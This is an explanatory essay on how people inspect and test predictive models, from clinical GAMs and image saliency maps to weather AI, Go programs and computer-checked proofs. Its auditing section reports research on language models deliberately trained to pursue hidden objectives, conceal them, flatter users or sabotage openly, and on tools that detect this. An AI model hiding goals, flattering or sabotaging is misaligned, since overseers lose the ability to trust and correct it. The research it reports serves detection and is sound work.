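*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) describes four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. In one, 1,250 people estimated the sale prices of flats on Manhattan's Upper West Side. About a fifth worked alone, and the rest had help from a linear regression. The researchers kept the predictions the same and varied how they presented the model. Some people saw its weights, such as $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, while others saw only a black box. The model used either two or eight facts about each flat.

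For each flat, participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. People who saw the weights of the two-input model guessed its predictions best, so they had understood it. But understanding the model didn't help them decide when to follow it. On ten ordinary flats, they departed from its predictions as much as people with the eight-input black box did. On average, participants would have been more accurate if they had copied the model.

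The last flat had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model adds $350,000 for every bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its prediction was far too high. People who could see this weight corrected the prediction less than people who couldn't. The model also overpriced a real flat with one bedroom and two bathrooms. For that flat, people who saw the weights made larger errors than people with a black box, and people with no model did best.

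| Participants | What the researchers changed | Effect of seeing the weights on correcting the model's large mistakes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,250 | Nothing (the original design) | Worse |
| 750 | Cut prices to a tenth, closer to the American median | Worse |
| 1,000 | Asked for people's own estimates before showing the model | No clear difference |
| 800 | Warned half the people that a flat had an unusual layout | Worse without the warning, no clear difference with it |

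Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think people who were busy with the weights overlooked the odd layout. Anchoring may also have contributed in the first two experiments, because people who understood the formula had just predicted, correctly, that it would give a very high price.

These participants were not property experts, and nobody asked them to look for faults in the formula. The researchers, who did look, saw the large weight on bathrooms, realised the model would overprice flats with too many, and chose their test flats accordingly. They say this would have been harder with a black box. The formula therefore helped the researchers examine the model but hindered the participants who used it. This is a reason to have someone read a model before release, but not to print its weights beside every prediction.

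### Data scientists who trusted the plots

Data scientists can also make mistakes when they inspect models. Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues watched 11 data scientists work with SHAP, a post-hoc explanation tool, and with a program that plots the curves of a GAM. The team had planted common faults in the data, such as replacing some people's ages with the average age, 38, which produced a spike in predicted income at that age. One participant noticed the spike, could not explain it, and decided that it made sense because the plot showed it so clearly. The team then surveyed 197 data scientists and found that few could accurately describe what the plots showed.

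*Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (2020) cites this over-trust alongside an earlier finding by Bussone and colleagues that users of clinical decision aids tend to rely on a model's recommendation over their own expertise. Kaur's result is a problem for readable models as well as for explanations of black boxes, because the GAM's curves were the model itself. People could see the spike, but noticing it helped only if they asked how the ages had got into the table.

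### Explanations of image models

With images there are usually no curves to read, so people depend on post-hoc explanations. LIME explains a single prediction by fitting a local surrogate, a simple model that imitates the black box f only near the case x. For a photograph, it divides the picture into patches, hides random selections of them, and records how f responds to each altered copy z. It then fits a linear model g with few terms by making

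Σ w(z) (f(z) − g(z))²

small, where the weight w(z) is larger for copies that resemble the original. The patches with the largest weights in g are the explanation. A saliency map uses the network's internal calculations instead. For each pixel xᵢ it works out |∂f/∂xᵢ|, the rate at which the score for a class would change if that pixel changed slightly, and it colours the pixels with the highest values. Both methods show where a model is sensitive, and a person has to judge whether it should be.

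Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin, who invented LIME, tested it in 2016 on a deliberately bad classifier. In its training pictures, every wolf was in snow and no husky was. The researchers showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, including a husky in snow that it had misclassified as a wolf. Ten students trusted the classifier, and 12 suggested that it might be using the snow. After the students saw LIME's explanations, only three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. This is a big improvement, although snow is easy to see and nearly half of the students had thought of it without the explanations.

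Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues found an accidental shortcut in a classifier that recognised horses in a standard collection of photographs. Their heat maps highlighted the bottom left corner of some pictures, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a source tag. When the researchers pasted the tag onto a picture of a car, the model classified the car as a horse. The held-out test had not exposed the problem because its horse pictures had the tag too.

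These successes don't show how often explanations miss a shortcut. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) measured this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using networks with known faults. They trained the networks on X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, and marked the training pictures of one class with a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. They called a network faulty if adding the mark to pictures from other classes changed its answer to the marked class more than 85% of the time.

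When the researchers knew which mark to look for and the pictures contained it, heat maps highlighted the tag and the stripes fairly well but often missed the blur. On pictures without the mark, the maps gave little sign that anything was wrong. They also tended to highlight the tag when the network was ignoring it, so a reader could have wrongly rejected a sound network.

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed network for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). They warned some people about possible shortcuts and said nothing to the others. The median answers were:

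| What people saw | Sound network, no warning | Faulty network, no warning | Sound network, warning | Faulty network, warning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Saliency map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Scores for named concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, no group conclusively rejected the faulty network. Among people who were warned, only those who saw scores for named concepts conclusively rejected it, and that method requires someone to name the suspected concept first. Saliency maps still helped somewhat. They lowered the median rating for the faulty network from 4 to 3 among people who had no warning, and a hospital could reasonably treat that much doubt as a reason to investigate.

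*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes how Adebayo and colleagues measured success. It statistically compares explanations of faulty and sound networks and finds that they often differ substantially in ways people can't see. If so, a program might detect shortcuts from explanations that people can't interpret.

### A physician edits a sepsis model

Clinicians reading GAM curves are better placed to find errors, since the curves are the model and the clinicians know the subject. Besides the pneumonia model, Wang and colleagues edited one that predicts whether a child in hospital will receive treatment for sepsis. It used data on 26,564 children and had an AUC of 0.865. A physician made the edits while discussing them with three other researchers on a video call.

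The curve for temperature rose at both ends, as it should, because fever and low temperature can be signs of sepsis. It also had a peak at about 96°F. The physician knew of no reason why a child at 96°F should be in more danger than one at 95°F, and removed the peak. Between 103°F and 104°F the risk dipped slightly. The team suspected that doctors had been waiting to see whether medicine would bring the fever down, and flattened the curve so that the model would not underestimate these children's risk. They also smoothed several small dips at higher temperatures. The physician feared that a child whose temperature was in one of these dips might die, and said, "Taking out unpredictable behaviors from a model to my mind is deeply safer."

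This is a reasonable view of the dips, but removing the peak at 96°F lowered some children's predicted risk, so it wasn't purely cautious. The team also kept a surprising pattern in which risk was lowest for children who breathed about five times a minute less than the normal rate for their age. Wang and colleagues say this makes sense because healthy adults breathe 12 to 15 times a minute, although the official normal range goes up to 20. They may be right, but the patients were children, and the example shows how easily a reader can find a reason to accept a curve.

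Nobody knew in advance which of these oddities were errors, so we can't tell from this exercise how many errors the physician caught or missed. A sensible curve may also depend on the fitting method. In *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020) found that different ways of fitting a GAM can produce equally accurate models with contradictory curves. They also found that GAMs using only a few inputs can miss patterns that matter for rare groups. A reader can't spot a problem in a curve that the model leaves out.

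### Language models as readers

A language model can process hundreds of curves without the fatigue that affects a human reader. In 2023 Benjamin Lengerich, Sebastian Bordt and colleagues gave one the curves of a GAM as text, and reported that it could describe them, point out surprising patterns and suggest repairs. They didn't test whether those patterns also appeared in data from new patients.

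In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained eight models to predict death or disability, including regressions, generalized additive models, sums of trees and neural networks. The data came from the International Stroke Trial, which enrolled 19,435 patients in the 1990s. They also made 24 copies with one flaw each. Some copies underestimated the risk for a group of patients, by enough to turn a 30% risk into 14%. Others reversed the effect of a known risk factor or had a sudden step in a curve. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra examined every model three times. It was not told which models had flaws, and it could only choose inputs and see the predictions.

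GPT-6 found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs and listed it first in 68 of them. The three failures were all on one model, which had the smallest reversed effect. A program that Liu and Yang had written to look for these three kinds of flaw found all 24. GPT-6's instructions also named the three kinds, so the result doesn't show how well it would find other kinds.

Many of GPT-6's reports were also false or trivial. Of the 1,089 reported problems that Liu and Yang could check, 60% failed the test they had set in advance. Most of these were real features of the models but very small. About 15% of the checkable reports described something Liu and Yang could not find in the model. GPT-6 reported at least one problem in 21 of its 24 runs on models without a planted flaw. A hospital would need someone to sort through GPT-6's reports.

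GPT-6 also listed 601 relationships in the unaltered models that doctors would not expect. Liu and Yang tested them on patients who joined the trial later, and 11% held, compared with 6% of random pairs of inputs. Some of the others may be real but too weak to detect in about 7,600 patients. A standard statistical search of the training data produced a shorter list, of which 28% held. When Liu and Yang first removed relationships that failed on the training data, the two methods did about equally well, at 33% and 30%. GPT-6 had described the models accurately, but many of the unexpected relationships in them were noise.

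The whole audit was done by querying the model as a black box. When Liu and Yang let GPT-6 read the weights of two neural networks, its descriptions of them hardly improved. So for a model with 25 named inputs, someone who can query it freely and knows which queries to make may not need to inspect its internals.

### The search for a hidden objective

A language model takes any text as input, so nobody can query it as thoroughly. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether people could find a problem that the researchers had deliberately trained into one. They first trained a version of Claude on invented documents about biases in reward models, the programs that score a chatbot's answers during training. According to the documents, for example, reward models give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. The researchers then trained Claude to exploit some of these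 biases and to conceal that it was doing so. Its hidden objective was to do whatever it predicted a reward model would score highly.

Four teams had three days to work out what was wrong with a model. Three of them had the model's weights and its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only exchange messages with the model, and it failed. This is some evidence that inspection helps, but access to the training data may also explain the result. A team could notice something odd inside the model and then search the training data for documents about it, or could start with the data. With only one team in the comparison group, luck may also have mattered.

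Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) repeated the game with AI agents as the investigators, which allows many attempts. A single agent won 13% of the time, and the win rate rose to 42% when another program pooled the findings of many agents. Using tools to read the model's internals and searching the training data were both important to winning.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) separates the two advantages by withholding the training data from investigators. Its tool turns a model's activations, the numbers the model computes while processing text, into sentences. One copy of the model writes a description of an activation, and another tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction. Investigators found the hidden motive in 12% to 15% of attempts with this tool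 and in less than 3% without it, even when they had other tools for reading internals. The tool sometimes describes things plainly not in the text, so Anthropic looks for repeated themes and tries to confirm them by other means.

This result shows that a model's internals can provide information that its behaviour and older tools didn't. They may also show whether a model thinks it is being tested but doesn't say so. On one coding benchmark, the descriptions suggested that Claude did this on 26% of problems, compared with less than 1% of ordinary conversations.

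Other work found smaller benefits. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 language models to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russian interests, and not to admit to it. An AI investigator that could only chat with a model identified its behaviour 35.5% of the time. The best extra tool raised this to 58% without access to the model's internals, by having another AI write many varied openings for the model to continue as plain text. Tools that read or altered internals raised average success from 40% to 47% on the easiest group of models, but made the investigator slightly worse on the models trained most strongly against confessing. Noisy readings sometimes misled it.

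In one case, the model only praised researchers from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. None of the internal tools helped the investigator find this. The investigator usually succeeded when a tool made the model write the user's messages, because the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic.

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) controlled more tightly what an outsider could learn by asking the model. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions by hidden rules, each using one to four of ten inputs. An AI investigator saw ten of a model's decisions and had to predict others. When the model had learned to explain its rule accurately, asking it worked at least as well as any tool for inspecting its internals. When the model gave no explanation, the investigator was right 75% of the time from the examples alone and nearly 80% with the best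 tool, which measures how strongly each input affects the decision. Several better-known tools gave no reliable benefit.

A planted behaviour might be easier to find than one that arose naturally. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, looked for natural ones. In one example, the model Gemma gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 attempts to explain a function that returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. The function's two settings were named "max" and "min". When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared once in 30 attempts. They collected many such edits and asked AI investigators to predict which of them would change a model's behaviour. The investigators did no better with three tools for reading a model's internals, including natural language autoencoders, than they did by reading the conversation.

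Both groups suggest a similar reason. Zhong and colleagues found that the unhelpful tools mostly reflected which input the model was reading, whether or not that input affected the decision. In Karvonen's experiment, the descriptions usually mentioned the edited words and the behaviour, but hardly ever identified one as the cause of the other. Changing the words and running the model again would show directly whether they caused the behaviour, but Karvonen's team had to forbid this so that the investigators would have something to predict.

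Auditing is easier when a model doesn't hide anything. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an AI agent identified three models that the team had trained to sabotage Anthropic openly, and did not accuse two harmless ones. Five models are too few to estimate an error rate.

### When to overrule a formula

When a reader notices something strange in a model, either the reader or the model could be wrong. Liu and Yang's results suggest that the reader is more often right, since all 17 well-established relationships they tested held in later patients and most of the surprising ones did not. But 68 of the surprising relationships did hold, and a doctor who deleted every unexpected pattern would have lost those too.

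The psychologist Paul Meehl started the main body of research on this question in 1954. He reviewed about twenty studies that compared experts' predictions, such as whether a prisoner would break parole, with those of a simple statistical formula. In almost all of them, the formula did as well as the experts or better. In 2000, William Grove and colleagues pooled 136 studies and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Experts were substantially better in only 6% to 16% of the studies, depending on the analysis.

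Meehl also described a case in which anyone should overrule the formula. A formula gives a probability of 0.9 that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, but then his doctor reports that the professor has just broken his leg. The formula doesn't account for broken legs because they are too rare to have affected it.

Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl concluded in 1989 that experts who are free to overrule a formula usually do worse than the formula alone, because they see too many exceptions and make more wrong changes than right ones. Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li later found the same pattern in 15 companies that had introduced a test for job applicants. Managers who more often hired against the test's advice ended up with worse employees on average.

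A short calculation shows why overruling is so difficult. Suppose a model's yes-or-no predictions are wrong in a share e of cases, and an expert reverses a share h of the wrong predictions and a share a of the right ones. Accuracy changes by

he − a(1 − e).

If the model is wrong 10% of the time, the expert improves on it only by reversing a share of its wrong predictions more than nine times as large as the share of right ones they reverse. An expert who reverses half of the wrong predictions and a tenth of the right ones lowers accuracy from 90% to 86%. The required ratio rises with the model's accuracy, and must be more than 49 if the model is wrong only 2% of the time.

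The asthma rule was a kind of broken-leg case, though it affected a whole group of patients. The doctors knew a definite fact that was missing from the model, the intensive care, and could say how it would make the prediction wrong. The physician who removed the peak at 96°F simply knew of no reason for it, which is much weaker grounds for an edit.

Even a plausible explanation for overruling a model may be false. For decades, doctors avoided giving beta-blockers to patients with heart failure because these drugs reduce the force of the heartbeat. If a GAM from that period had shown fewer deaths among patients who took them, a cardiologist would probably have said that doctors had given the drugs only to healthier patients, and removed the effect. But trials in the 1990s found that beta-blockers cut deaths in heart failure by about a third. On a plot, this pattern would have looked the same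 as the asthma pattern, since in both cases something that doctors considered dangerous appeared to protect people, and nobody could have told the two apart by inspecting the model more closely.

### What inspection finds, and how to test the rest

Inspection works best on errors that people can trace to a specific fact about how the data was collected. A loan officer knows that a new applicant has made no payments yet, and a nurse knows that staff leave a heart rate blank when it's normal. Such facts are often missing from the data, so testing on more of the same data would not reveal them, but someone who already knows them only has to recognise the problem. People also do well when they already suspect that the model uses a particular shortcut and need to confirm it.

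People are much worse at finding shortcuts that are hard to see, such as a blurred background, or small errors in a long list of oddities. They are also bad at noticing an unusual case while they are busy using the model. A strange pattern with no known cause should usually be tested before anyone edits the model, because it could be noise, a flaw in the records or a discovery.

Nobody has yet run the experiment that would best measure the value of a readable model. Researchers could take models with nearly the same accuracy, such as Liu and Yang's stroke models, plant flaws in some of them, and randomly assign doctors to four groups. One group would read the curves of a GAM, the second would query a black box freely, the third would see post-hoc explanations of the black box, and the fourth would get only the data and the test scores. The researchers would not tell the doctors what kinds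 of flaw to expect, and they would count false alarms as well as flaws found. With about 80 doctors in each group, they would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference if one group found 60% of the flaws and another found 80%.

Planted flaws can't show whether doctors are right about the strange patterns that models learn by themselves. To find out, researchers could train a GAM on hospital records about a treatment that is already in a randomised trial. Before the results came out, doctors would mark the effects they wanted to edit and say what each one should be. The trial would then show whether the model or the doctors had been closer to the measured effect. Each trial would settle only one or two patterns, so researchers would need dozens to learn how often an expert's edit improves a model.

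## When new data are plentiful or answers can be checked

A forecaster can check predictions of tomorrow's temperature the next day at thousands of places, whereas a doctor who edits a survival model may wait years to learn whether the edit was right. David Cox thought that black-box models could suit short-term forecasting, and weather services have now tried them on a large scale.

### Weather models scored every day

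The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs two global forecasting systems side by side. The older one, the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS), solves physical equations for the movement of air, heat and moisture. The newer one, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), is a neural network that learned from decades of records how the atmosphere changes. A version that makes single forecasts went into daily use in February 2025, and one that makes ensembles followed in July. An ensemble is a set of perhaps fifty forecasts whose spread shows how uncertain the weather is.

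Both systems start from an "analysis", ECMWF's best estimate of the current state of the atmosphere, which combines new observations with a recent physics-based forecast. When the forecast day arrives, staff compare the forecast with that day's analysis and with readings from weather stations. For an ensemble x₁, …, xₘ and an outcome y, a standard score is the continuous ranked probability score,

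CRPS = average of |xⱼ − y| − ½ × average of |xⱼ − xₖ| over all pairs,

and lower is better. Suppose three forecasts give 18, 20 and 22 degrees, and the temperature turns out to be 21. The first average is 1.67 and the second is 2.67, so the score is 0.33. If all three forecasts had been 20, the score would have been 1. An ensemble therefore does better when its spread covers the outcome than when it is confidently wrong by one degree.

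The black box is ahead on scores like these. Haiden and Chevallier, in *Forecast performance 2025*, report that AIFS errors are typically 5% to 15% lower than IFS errors for forecasts several days ahead. For rain, the advantage is half a day to a day, so a five-day AIFS forecast is about as good as an IFS forecast for four to four and a half days ahead. The second version of the AIFS, in use since 12 May 2026, also predicts waves and snow cover, and according to ECMWF (2026) it does so better than the newest version of the IFS.

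The physics model is still necessary. Its grid spacing is 9 km, compared with 31 km for the AIFS, and ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* calls it indispensable for fine detail and for the links between air, sea and land. It also helps produce the analysis that the AIFS starts from.

Daily scoring did not catch every fault before release. According to ECMWF (2026), the first AIFS performed very well initially, but then isolated dots of false rain, nicknamed "rain pox", appeared on its maps. The network had learned a physically wrong link between soil moisture and rainfall. A retrained version removed the dots on 31 July, five months after the launch (ECMWF, 2025). People could spot the fault without reading the network's weights, but they had to look at the maps and know what rain looks like. A hospital model usually outputs a single number, which gives a doctor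 much less information for spotting a fault.

ECMWF also knew in advance about a distribution shift that would affect the AIFS. The 2026 upgrade of the IFS changed the analysis, especially over sea ice, and *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1* (Chantry, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that the new inputs made the existing AIFS worse. The team retrained it with five months of trial data from the upgraded system. Errors in Arctic surface temperature, measured against the new analysis, were still up to 30% higher than before, though the increase was less evident against real observations. The team knew the size of the problem before the switch because it could run both versions on the same days and score them.

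### Storms stronger than any in the data

Even a weather service that scores its forecasts every day has few extreme storms to test them on, and it can't test them on a storm stronger than any on record until one occurs. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) created this situation artificially in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* They trained FourCastNet, a neural network that forecasts weather, on different selections of data from 1979 to 2015, then tested it on 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 that reached Category 5, the highest hurricane category.

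| Training data | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
| --- | --- |
| Everything | Fairly good, though somewhat too weak |
| A random quarter removed, but no strong storms | About the same |
| All moments with a storm of Category 3 or above removed | Far too weak |
| The same, but removed in one ocean region only | Some skill in that region |

The air pressure at a storm's centre falls as the storm strengthens. The network trained without strong tropical storms had no tropical pressures below 988 hectopascals in its training data. It rarely forecast a pressure below 980, although the pressure in every real storm fell below 970. When a forecast started from a storm already below 988, the network predicted that the storm would weaken. A coastal town that relied on these forecasts would have prepared for only a moderate hurricane.

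This did not show up in the usual scores, where all versions did equally well on global weather, tropical weather and weaker storms. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure that cyclones cover only about 0.5% of the globe in climate simulations. If a model's error doubled in those areas and stayed the same everywhere else, its average error would rise by only about half a percent.

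Inspection might not have helped either. Inside a real cyclone, the pull of low pressure roughly balances the forces from the wind's rotation, and a physicist could reasonably check whether a model's forecasts keep this balance. Sun and colleagues found that, near the storm's centre, the balance failed about as badly in forecasts from the network trained on everything as in those from the network trained without strong storms. The check found a real flaw, but it didn't distinguish the useful model from the dangerous one. Removing strong storms from the training data and then testing on them did distinguish the two, but this required 25 trained networks and about 700 days of computing on a single high-end chip.

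This result doesn't necessarily show that AI models can't extrapolate. Early in 2026 a team led by Zhang reported that AI models also underestimated record heat, cold and wind, and took this as a sign that they can't. Two studies from October 2026 dispute that interpretation. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) points out that these models make a single forecast and are trained to minimise squared error, so they predict an average of the possible outcomes. Suppose the record is 40 degrees, and tomorrow has a 30% chance of reaching 43 and a 70% chance of reaching 37. The forecast with the lowest expected squared error is 38.8. If the temperature reaches 43, this forecast will look like a failure to extrapolate, even though no other forecast would have had a lower expected squared error.

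An ensemble avoids the problem because some of its members can forecast values beyond the record. Wessel and colleagues found that 39% to 45% of record temperatures over land in 2022 were above every member of the IFS ensemble, compared with 9% to 17% for WeatherNext 2, a neural network from Google. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) tested four AI ensembles. At the record threshold, all four beat the IFS on heat and cold, by 18% to 41% two days ahead, but results for wind were mixed. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) found that even models that produce a single forecast provide useful information about extremes after recalibration.

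Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks from the percentages. For heat far beyond the record, Van Velthoven and colleagues had only 28 cases, some of them probably from the same heatwave. At the record threshold, about 99% of WeatherNext 2's advantage on heat came from fewer false alarms, not from better forecasts of the records that were broken. Results can also depend on which temperature data the forecasts are scored against. One AI ensemble beat the IFS on ordinary temperature forecasts when the researchers scored both against ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather, but its error two days ahead was 58% higher than the IFS's when they used ECMWF's operational analysis. Wessel's team did confirm its results with station readings.

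The October studies are consistent with the storm experiment, because a local record may not be new to a model trained on the whole world. A temperature that breaks the record in London is ordinary in Madrid. Similarly, a network with no strong Atlantic storms in its training data could learn something from Pacific ones. None of these studies shows how well a model will forecast a storm stronger than any that has occurred anywhere. For storms within the range of experience, AI models now predict the path better than physics-based models do, but they are worse at predicting the strength. Chalumeau and colleagues found that FGN, the method behind WeatherNext 2, gave better location forecasts than the IFS for about 90% of 41 cyclones in 2025, but the peak winds it predicted were too weak.

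### The same atmosphere fifty years ahead

Labels become scarcer as forecasts reach further ahead. In December 2026, ECMWF's *AIFS-SUBS* (2026) announced experimental machine-learned forecasts up to six weeks ahead. A year contains fewer than nine separate six-week periods, so showing that these forecasts work will take much longer than it did for next-day temperature forecasts.

A projection of the average climate in the 2070s can't be checked against the outcome until around 2080, long after people have built the sea walls that depend on it. Testing the model on past weather helps only partly, because the air will contain more carbon dioxide than in any year of the training data. A network could predict the weather very well for every day since 1979 and still be wrong about a warmer world.

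In 2020 Zeke Hausfather and colleagues compared 17 climate projections, published between 1970 and 2007, with the warming that followed. Ten matched the observed temperatures, and 14 did after the researchers accounted for differences between actual emissions and those the modellers had assumed. This record is encouraging for physics-based models, but it consists of only 17 projections in fifty years, all for the same planet.

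Most of the confidence in climate models therefore comes from understanding the physics. Physicists can measure in a laboratory how much heat carbon dioxide absorbs, and they can check a model's treatment of it separately, much as engineers test the parts of an airbag. Clouds are harder, and modellers have to approximate them. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change still put the likely long-run warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide at between 2.5 and 4°C. Understanding the physics narrows the range but doesn't replace the missing data.

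Black-box models can serve as fast copies of physical models. Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026), in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, accept an opaque copy as long as it reproduces the original's predictions and people know the range in which it does. Running the original produces new labels for testing the copy. Such a test can show that the copy matches the physical model, but the argument that the physical model matches the world has to rest on the physics.

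Sun and colleagues doubt that a copy trained only on observed weather could do more than that. People hope to use such models to generate thousands of years of artificial weather and count the rare disasters. But if a network can't produce storms stronger than those it learned from, the extra years will contain no information about stronger storms. Checking the count would take at least several hundred years of real weather records, which nobody has.

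### Go programs that play themselves

Liang (2025) observes in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* that an analyst who had unlimited data and computing power and cared only about accuracy would not restrict a model's form. The board game Go comes close to this ideal, because a program can play against itself as often as its computing power allows, and the rules determine who won each game. KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, learned this way and is far better than any human player.

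Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program solely to beat KataGo. It could query KataGo's network for its move in any position but couldn't see the network's weights. The first successful attack made KataGo end the game too early, which the researchers fixed with a simple rule. They then trained another attacker, using about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. This attacker leads KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures all of it. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stays above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until the last move.

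The attacker plays Go so poorly that amateurs beat it. One of the researchers, a strong player, learned the trick from the attacker's games and used it without a computer to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. He won even after giving the bot nine free stones at the start, and a human professional with that lead would almost never lose to anyone.

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions where the trick was under way. The table gives the attacker's results before and after this change. With more search, KataGo examines more positions before each move.

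| KataGo | Positions searched per move | Games the attacker won |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 4,096 | 97% |
| Original | 10 million | 72% |
| Retrained, against the old attacker | 32 | 0 of 50 |
| Retrained, against an attacker with further training | 4,096 | 47% |
| Retrained, against an attacker with further training | 100,000 | 17.5% |

Retraining had made the program immune to one attacker, but a slightly different version of the same trick still worked. The attacker needed more computing per win, so with enough retraining, finding the trick might eventually take too much computing. In 2024 Tom Tseng and others from the same group tried three stronger defences, including repeated rounds of attack and retraining and a different type of network. Newly trained attackers beat all three, mostly with new forms of the ring.

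Practice games sample the positions that arise when two copies of KataGo both play well. If a hundred million of these games contained no disaster involving a ring, the rule of three would put the rate of such disasters below three in a hundred million games of that kind. That bound would not apply to games against an opponent who sets out to build a ring, and KataGo lost 97% of those. A weather forecaster has no such opponent, but borrowers who want a loan may look for a lender's weak points, and people who want to get past a spam filter may look for the filter's.

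Go is not clear evidence for inspection either. People had used KataGo and studied its games for years without noticing the weakness, and the researchers found it by testing, though with an opponent designed to make the program fail. They then looked inside the network, comparing two positions that differed by a single stone, one with a complete ring and one without, and found a few units deep in the network that reacted very differently. They could find these units because the opponent had already produced the position to examine.

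### Proofs that a computer can check

A black box that gives 83 and 97 as the factors of 8,051 doesn't need to explain itself, because anyone can multiply them. Some much harder problems have this property too. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's model Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which for large enough s is

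ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

and which mathematicians extend to other complex numbers. It says that, apart from a known set of exceptions, ζ(s) is zero only where the real part of s is one half. This determines how evenly the prime numbers are spread.

*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) gives the proof's length as 17 million lines, far more than anyone could read with care. But Alpöge released it in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. Lean's core, a small program, accepts a step only if it follows from earlier ones by fixed logical rules. The Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain Lean and its library of mathematics, certified the proof the day after its release, following several independent checks. A 76,000-line version appeared five days after the original. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein confirmed both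 versions with separate computer checks, described in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

How Claude came up with the steps makes no difference to whether they are correct. Suppose that only one in a thousand of a model's attempted proofs is right, and that the checker accepts every correct proof but also, through some bug, one wrong proof in a million. The chance that an accepted proof is right is

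0.001 / (0.001 + 0.999 × 0.000001) ≈ 99.9%.

The model's own accuracy, 0.1%, would be hopeless in a hospital. Here its failures cost only computing time, because the checker throws them out.

People still have to read the statement of the theorem. If someone had defined the zeta function wrongly, Lean could have certified a valid proof of a different theorem. But the statement takes only a few lines and relies on definitions that many mathematicians have used and examined. A specialist can check it in an afternoon, and no one has to inspect the network's huge number of weights.

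### Discovery and justification

In 1938 Hans Reichenbach distinguished the context of discovery, in which someone thinks of an idea, from the context of justification, in which people establish whether it is true. For example, the chemist August Kekulé said that he thought of the ring shape of benzene after dreaming of a snake biting its own tail, but nobody accepts or rejects the ring because of the dream.

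Eamon Duede applies the distinction to neural networks in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*. He argues that scientists often use a model they don't understand only to find a conclusion, which they then justify by ordinary means. This is his reply to critics who had argued that such a model can't justify a conclusion. One of his examples comes from the mathematics of knots. Researchers trained a network to predict an algebraic property of a knot from its geometric measurements, and its success suggested that the two were related. They checked which inputs mattered most and narrowed the relationship down to three measurements. Their first conjecture was false, but they corrected it and proved the new version, and the proof doesn't rely on the network.

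Gambhir and colleagues hold that a genuine scientific discovery must be highly interpretable, but their apparent disagreement with Duede is mostly about what "discovery" means. They use the word for a finished result that scientists can check and relate to what they already know, while Duede uses it for the step that produces a candidate. Both would reject a claim supported only by the output of a network that nobody understood.

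A patient's risk score is a claim of that kind. Suppose a model gives a woman with pneumonia an 8% chance of dying, and her doctor has to decide today whether to admit her. No calculation or experiment can independently confirm the 8%. Her later survival wouldn't confirm it either, because survival is 92% likely if her risk is 8% and 80% likely if it is 20%, which favours the lower figure by a factor of only 1.15. The main evidence for the number is the model's record on other patients and what people know about how the model works. The idea and its justification therefore both have to come from the model, and all the earlier problems with small tests and changed conditions apply again.

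Some medical predictions can be checked only in part. If a model marks a suspicious spot on a scan, a biopsy can show whether it is cancer, and the doctor need not know why the model marked it. But doctors don't biopsy patients whose scans the model judged clear, so biopsies reveal the model's false alarms but not the tumours it missed. The same limit is harmless with proofs, because mathematicians are no worse off than before if Claude fails to prove a theorem, whereas a tumour that goes undetected keeps growing.

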